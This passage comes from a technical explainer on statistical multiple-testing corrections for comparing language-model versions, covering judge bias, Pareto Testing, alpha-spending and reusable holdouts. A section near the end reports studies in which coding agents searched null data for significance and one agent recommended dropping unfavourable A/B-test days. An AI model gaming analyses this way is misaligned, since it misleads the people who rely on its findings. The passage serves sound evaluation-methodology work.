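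The number of random shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,000, which a full Bonferroni correction for 1,000 probes raises to 0.1. An evaluator who computes a separate shuffled p-value for each probe therefore cannot reject any null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, however large the change. The evaluator would need at least 19,999 shuffles. The maximum-statistic method avoids this problem because it compares its p-value directly with 0.05.

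### Errors of the judge

All the methods above control errors about the judge's marks, which may differ from errors about behaviour. If the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for both versions, the evaluator loses power but gets no extra false positives. A judge that detects 90% of real flattery and wrongly marks 10% of other replies turns a true difference of 0.24 into an expected 0.19.

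A judge that makes more mistakes on one version than on the other is a serious problem, because splitting the data doesn't protect against it. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, for instance, and a new version may write longer ones. Suppose neither version flatters anyone, but the judge wrongly marks 5% of the old version's replies and 20% of the new version's as flattering. The same judge scores the screening and estimation samples, so the false difference appears in both. With 500 fresh transcripts per version, it would be about seven standard errors from zero. The ranking will also tend to select the probes on which the judge is most biased.

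*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a realistic example in which six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The average of their scores agreed well with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 (1 would be perfect agreement). A standard test on the models' scores found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.0002, but on trained raters' scores for all the same essays, the p-value was 0.47.

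High agreement does not rule out such errors. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge with little random noise makes even a small bias statistically significant. For yes/no marks, higher agreement lowered the risk, but the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

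Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form, for each version,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all transcripts + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled transcripts.

The standard error includes the uncertainty in the correction. In the essay example, correcting with 30 human-labelled essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. Across 300 random choices of essays to label, the corrected analysis led to a false finding 3.7% of the time. The labelled transcripts must be a random sample, and the evaluator must not have used them to tune the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum.

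The human labels limit the power. If N transcripts have judge marks, L of them also have human labels, and r is the correlation between the two, the data are worth about

L/(1 − r²(1 − L/N))

human labels. With 30 of 50 transcripts labelled and r² = 0.4, this is about 36. Labelling 30 transcripts per version on all 1,000 probes would take 60,000 human judgements, while doing so for 20 probes would take 1,200. This is a strong reason to screen. The evaluator can rank all the probes by the judge's marks on one set of transcripts, then collect human labels for the chosen 20 on another.

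### Comparisons of many models

Most recent work on multiple testing in AI evaluation compares many models on one benchmark, so the hypotheses concern pairs of models instead of probes. In August 2026 Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at 0.05 without correction gave an FWER of 0.192, and the Bonferroni correction reduced it to 0.042. The uncorrected rate was lower than the roughly 0.265 expected from six independent tests because pairs that share a model have correlated results.

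Arawjo's study, from September 2026, compared eleven ways of handling the p-values from all pairs of 3 to 20 models, including no correction at all. The table gives the averages for some of them. Power here means the chance that the best model differs significantly from every other:

| Method | FWER, yes/no marks | Power, yes/no marks | FWER, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
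| Bonferroni | 0.023 | 0.210 | 0.031 | 0.393 |
| Holm | 0.023 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.405 |
| Shaffer | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.031 | 0.416 |
| Romano–Wolf | 0.035 | 0.228 | 0.040 | 0.415 |
| Westfall–Young | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.049 | 0.416 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.025 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.455 |

The more elaborate methods gained only about two percentage points of power over Bonferroni. Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's resampling method for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer. With yes/no marks, the resampling methods sometimes exceeded the target error rate in small samples. For example, Westfall and Young's method reached 0.069 with 50 items.

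These results only partly carry over to probes. Shaffer's method uses the fact that if models A and B are equal and B and C are equal, then A and C must be equal. Hypotheses about different behaviours, such as flattery and refusals, are not logically linked in this way. Both simulations also measured false positives when there were no real differences between the models, which tests only weak control. That is why Benjamini–Hochberg appears to control the FWER in the table, although it does not when some null hypotheses are false.

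*evalci* (Chandrahas, July 2026) reanalysed a public table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired analysis would probably have more power and might find fewer non-significant gaps.

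Arawjo cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The share that corrected for multiple testing can't be higher and is probably much lower. No comparable count seems to exist for system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In draft guidance, the US standards institute NIST now asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty.

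### Choosing a configuration with Pareto Testing

Machine-learning researchers already use screening followed by a test on separate data to choose settings for a model. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, consider a developer who wants the cheapest configuration that keeps certain risks, such as a loss of accuracy, below fixed limits. Each configuration has its own null hypothesis, that at least one of its risks is above the limit. Rejecting it certifies the configuration as safe. The method has four steps:

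1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, find the Pareto-optimal configurations, those that no other configuration beats on every objective. Order them by how likely they seem to pass.
3. On the second part, test them in that order, each at the full error rate, and stop at the first one that fails.
4. Among those that passed, choose the one that does best on the remaining objectives, such as cost.

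The FWER stays at or below the chosen rate for the same reason as in Zhao and colleagues' ordered version of cross-screening. Step 4 may reuse the second part of the data because the guarantee covers all the certified configurations at once, including whichever one the developer picks. FDR control would not justify this reuse, since the cheapest configuration on the list could be a false discovery.

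Testing hypotheses in order can save a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system prompt keeps the rate of harmful replies below 10%, and finds none in the test transcripts. At the 0.05 level, 29 transcripts are enough, but a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 candidate prompts would raise that to 94.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on 6,480 configurations of a small language model, which differed in how much of the computation the model skipped. They allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the limit on lost accuracy. When they chose the configuration that looked best without correcting for the search, it exceeded the limit more than 10% of the time. Pareto Testing kept the rate within 10% and found configurations that needed less computation than those from the other valid methods on all five text-classification tasks.

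The method suits this problem because the developer needs only one good configuration, so it matters little if the screen drops many others. It matters more to an evaluator looking for every harmful change between two versions, who could miss some when the screen drops a probe or when testing stops at the first failure.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) later applied Pareto Testing to systems that locate sounds. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) describe a version based on a graph of the candidates' expected reliability and use it to choose prompts for a language model. They also cover methods that collect data in stages, where an ordinary p-value is invalid if the developer keeps checking the results.

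## Probes chosen after earlier results have been seen

The single-split proof covers one list of probes, fixed before the evaluator looks at the estimation half. But few evaluators stop at one list. They may refine a flattery probe after it narrowly misses significance, and an automated auditor may revise its hypotheses dozens of times. Once results from the estimation half influence the choice of later probes, that half has become screening data.

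### Two rounds on the same transcripts

Suppose no behaviour has changed. In round 1 the evaluator ranks the 1,000 probes on the screening half and tests the top 20 on the estimation half. None passes, but about ten differ in the expected direction. The evaluator takes these ten as signs that the model has become more ingratiating, adds their marks into one score, and in round 2 tests that score on the same estimation half.

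If the probes are independent, the score passes a one-sided test at 0.05 about 90% of the time. The evaluator picked the ten probes because their z-statistics were positive, so those statistics average about 0.8, and the combined z is about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5. Correcting for all 21 tests lowers the error rate only to about 30%, because the evaluator could have formed about a million different scores from the 20 probes and used the round 1 results to choose which one to test.

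The single-split proof begins by fixing the screening half, which fixes the list of probes. In round 2 the list also depends on the round 1 results, so the proof would have to fix those too, and they come from the estimation half. Given those results, that half's transcripts no longer have their original distribution, because they are known to be ones in which these ten probes lean upwards. The p-value for the score is therefore not valid.

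Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show the same effect on a larger scale. They generated random labels and 10,000 random features for 10,000 training observations and 10,000 holdout observations. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was right on more than 63% of the holdout set, although no classifier could exceed 50% on new data. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation would not have solved the problem because the analyst would still check the features and the final classifier on the same data.

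### New transcripts and a divided error rate

The simplest remedy is to collect new transcripts for each round and divide α among the rounds, giving round r a share αᵣ. By the single-split proof, the FWER within round r is at most αᵣ, so the FWER across all rounds is at most the sum of the shares, which is α.

Statisticians call this alpha-spending. It works even if the number of rounds isn't known in advance, as long as the shares never add up to more than 0.05. The table gives three schedules. The last makes αᵣ proportional to r to the power −1.6, an example from *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026).

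| Round | Five equal shares | Halving each time | Proportional to r^−1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0219 |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.0063 | 0.0038 |
| 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0031 | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| All later rounds | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0131 |

Later rounds have less power. In round 5 of the halving schedule, each of 20 probes has a threshold of about 0.00008. To have a 50% chance of detecting a given change, the evaluator needs about 80% more transcripts than at a threshold of 0.0025. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) proves that, when the shares shrink like a power of r, the expected number of discoveries stays finite however many hypotheses the analyst tests.

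According to *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024), alpha-spending controls the FWER under any dependence between the p-values. Reusing transcripts is still unsafe, because alpha-spending requires each p-value to be valid for its hypothesis and reuse makes it invalid. The paper also describes adaptive spending, a more powerful variant that aims to use up the error budget only on true null hypotheses. This variant needs independent p-values, which probes scored on the same transcripts do not provide.

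An evaluator who expects the early tests to succeed can instead run the tests in order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first failure, as in Pareto Testing. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) gives a version of this rule for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. If all the tests use one estimation half, the evaluator must fix the order before running any. If each test uses new transcripts, the evaluator can choose the next probe after seeing the last result.

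### Collecting more data on the same probe

Sometimes an evaluator wants more transcripts for a promising probe rather than a new probe. Adding transcripts until an ordinary p-value falls below its threshold inflates the error rate, because every look is another chance of a false positive. E-values allow repeated looks because the evaluator can multiply those from successive batches. Madras and colleagues convert the p-value from each new batch into

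e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where the analyst fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. If the null hypothesis is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier batches. The chance that the running product ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, whenever the analyst stops.

For 20 probes the threshold is again 400. With κ = ½, a batch with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three batches at 0.01 bring the product to only 125, although a single test on all three together would have a p-value of about 0.00003. A fourth brings it to 625, which is above the threshold. The method therefore loses a lot of power, but it lets the evaluator stop at any time. It does not let the evaluator test a new probe on old transcripts that helped to suggest it. The new probe's product starts at 1 and can grow only with later data.

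### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues keep a single holdout set and limit what the analyst can learn from it. Their Thresholdout algorithm answers questions about averages, such as the rate of yes on a probe. The analyst can explore the training set freely, but can use the holdout set only through these steps:

1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. Add random noise to T.
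2. For each question, calculate the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the gap between them is below the noisy threshold, with fresh noise added for this question, return the training average.
4. Otherwise return the holdout average plus noise, reduce B by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

Most of Thresholdout's answers reveal only that the training and holdout averages are close. The noise it adds hides the influence of any single observation, so the analyst can't fit later questions to chance features of the holdout set. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout correctly showed that the classifier was no better than chance, to within its threshold of 0.04.

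The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the true average. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of misleading training averages grows more slowly than the square of that size.

This guarantee covers the accuracy of estimates and does not control the FWER. Thresholdout gives no p-values, and an evaluator cannot use an answer that may be off by τ to tell an unchanged behaviour from one that changed slightly. An evaluator could get family-wise control by reporting only differences larger than the possible error, but the theorem would require far too much data. For 1,000 questions, τ = 0.1, β = 0.05 and a budget of one, its formula gives a holdout set of about 1.7 million observations. With that many transcripts, Bonferroni-corrected tests of 1,000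 fixed probes could detect a difference of about 0.3 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues state that the values in the proof are not intended for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise than the proof requires.

The second algorithm, SparseValidate, is better suited to significance tests. It gives only yes/no answers and stops after a set number of yeses. This limits the sequences of answers the analyst could have received, and therefore the follow-up questions they could have asked, so a Bonferroni correction can cover all of those questions.

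Suppose the evaluator learns only which of the 20 probes passed in round 1, and continues only if at most one did. There are 21 possible results, so there are at most 21 possible lists of 20 probes for round 2, or 420 possible tests. If each round gets half of α, the threshold in round 2 is 0.025/420, or about 0.00006. This controls the FWER on reused transcripts as long as the evaluator doesn't see the p-values or read the estimation transcripts between rounds. However, the threshold is nearly as strict as the one for 1,000 probes and applies to only half the data.

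### Probes written by a model

When a language model proposes which differences to test, there is no definite number of hypotheses, m, to correct for, so the evaluator has to test its proposals on data that was not used to generate them. The same is true of a human reader's hunches.

Pope and colleagues use this design. They divide the prompts into groups by topic, and for each group a language model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second model then scores how well individual responses to held-out prompts fit the hypothesis, without knowing which model wrote them. A rank test compares the scores, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects within each set of prompts at 5%. The table gives the average number of confirmed hypotheses over three runs:

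| Intervention | Persona prompts (135 hypotheses) | BOLD, open-ended completions (50) | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

None of the 135 hypotheses was confirmed, which is reassuring because a procedure that regularly found false differences would probably have confirmed some. Even when a hypothesis is confirmed, parts of it may be wrong, because it often combines several differences and is tested only on whether it helps a model tell the two sets of responses apart. The correction controls only the FDR, so an evaluator who needs each claim to hold could apply the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/135, or 0.00037, to the same p-values.

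*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) also uses held-out responses, to measure how often a hypothesis applies and how often it identifies the right model when it does. These counts are easy to test for significance. If a useless hypothesis is right half the time, being right in 30 of 40 independent cases has a one-sided p-value of about 0.001.

Madras and colleagues measured the false discovery rate (FDR) of an investigator agent with and without a held-out test. The agent queried a model, kept a research log and reported the behaviours it considered real. The researchers then checked each reported behaviour with 100 new queries. Without a held-out test, the agent reported 7.5 behaviours per run in the text tasks, of which 4.0 were confirmed. The estimated FDR was 0.27 for text and 0.53 for images. When they reserved half of the agent's queries for a test based on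 e-values, the FDR fell to 0.02 for text and 0.10 for images, but the number of confirmed behaviours per run also fell, from 4.0 to 3.0 for text and from 3.5 to 2.4 for images.

DISCO chooses hypotheses over many rounds and runs new queries in each. In its stricter version, the model that chooses the next hypothesis receives only which of three broad ranges each earlier hypothesis's e-value falls into, not the target's responses. This restriction lets DISCO correct for the number of hypotheses it tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. In the text tasks, it confirmed 7.1 behaviours per run, compared with 4.4 for a similar method that fixes the maximum, and both had an FDR of at most 0.01.

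### How often agents search for significance

An agent with access to all the data can go through many rounds of choice before it reports anything. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated an employment programme with no effect on any outcome, and asked coding agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". The share of runs in which the agent reported a p-value of 0.05 or less was

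- 98% for GPT-6-Luna,
- 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol,
- 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5,
- 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. Picking the smallest of 18 independent p-values would give a significant result about 60% of the time, so the agents with the highest rates probably also searched over subgroups and statistical models. Some agents corrected for multiple testing, but their results were still invalid because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

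The selected analyses were sound on new data, where the programs that GPT-6-Luna wrote rejected the null hypothesis in only 4.1 to 5.9% of simulated data sets. When there is no new data, Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on hundreds of random subsamples, measuring how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable, and raising the p-value accordingly. This reduced the rejection rate from 98% to 5.1%. With a real effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, the corrected test rejected 49.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the agents' programs on new data. The correction is only approximately valid, and it covers a single chosen analysis, so it does not control the FWER over a list of probes.

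In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next, and then report one of the 100. Some agents had instructions describing a belief that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and others the opposite belief. The two groups got nearly identical results in round 1, but the gap between them grew with each round and widened again when the agents chose what to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Across all four topics in the study, 86% of the reported analyses passed a methodological review by another AI model, so a reader of the final report would rarely detect the search.

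Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect of the assigned beliefs with Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna also found significance in 98% of the data sets with no effects, so a model unaffected by an assigned belief can still search for significant results.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that in some sessions an agent recommended practices such as dropping days with unfavourable results. The company now audits completed sessions for requests or proposals to use such practices.

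Registering the analysis in advance is the traditional safeguard, but it is weak when anyone can run the model before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not yet been released. An evaluator who compares successive versions could easily do this by fixing the probes, the judge and the tests before the next version comes out.

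### Why reused benchmarks have often held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, often with less overfitting than theory allows. In 2019 researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images. Improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. A 2019 study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little evidence of severe overfitting, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026).

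One explanation is that the worst-case results assume an adversary who designs each question to exploit the test set, which ordinary researchers do not do. Another is that only a limited amount of information from the test set can end up in a model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI research agents, discusses a proposal to measure overfitting by how long a description an expert would need to rebuild the model without having seen the test results. A short description leaves little room for chance features of the test set. SparseValidate relies on a similar argument.

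Leaderboards can also limit feedback deliberately. The Ladder mechanism reports a new best score only when the improvement is large enough. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* studies a related scheme and includes experiments on language-model benchmarks with several tasks. Users can choose how to weight the tasks, but learn only an estimate of the best score so far.

None of this protects a benchmark whose answers are public. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a small model trained on the test answers beat the leaderboard's best score on nine of the ten tests in HELM Lite, a widely used collection.

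The reassuring evidence is about model rankings. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would inflate the score by about 3.2 standard errors, or 0.6 points. This would hardly affect a ranking of models that are several points apart.

A significance test divides the difference by its standard error, so the inflation of 3.2 standard errors looks like strong evidence however large the test set is. In the running example, with 50 transcripts per version and rates near one half, this is an apparent difference of about 32 percentage points in a behaviour that has not changed.
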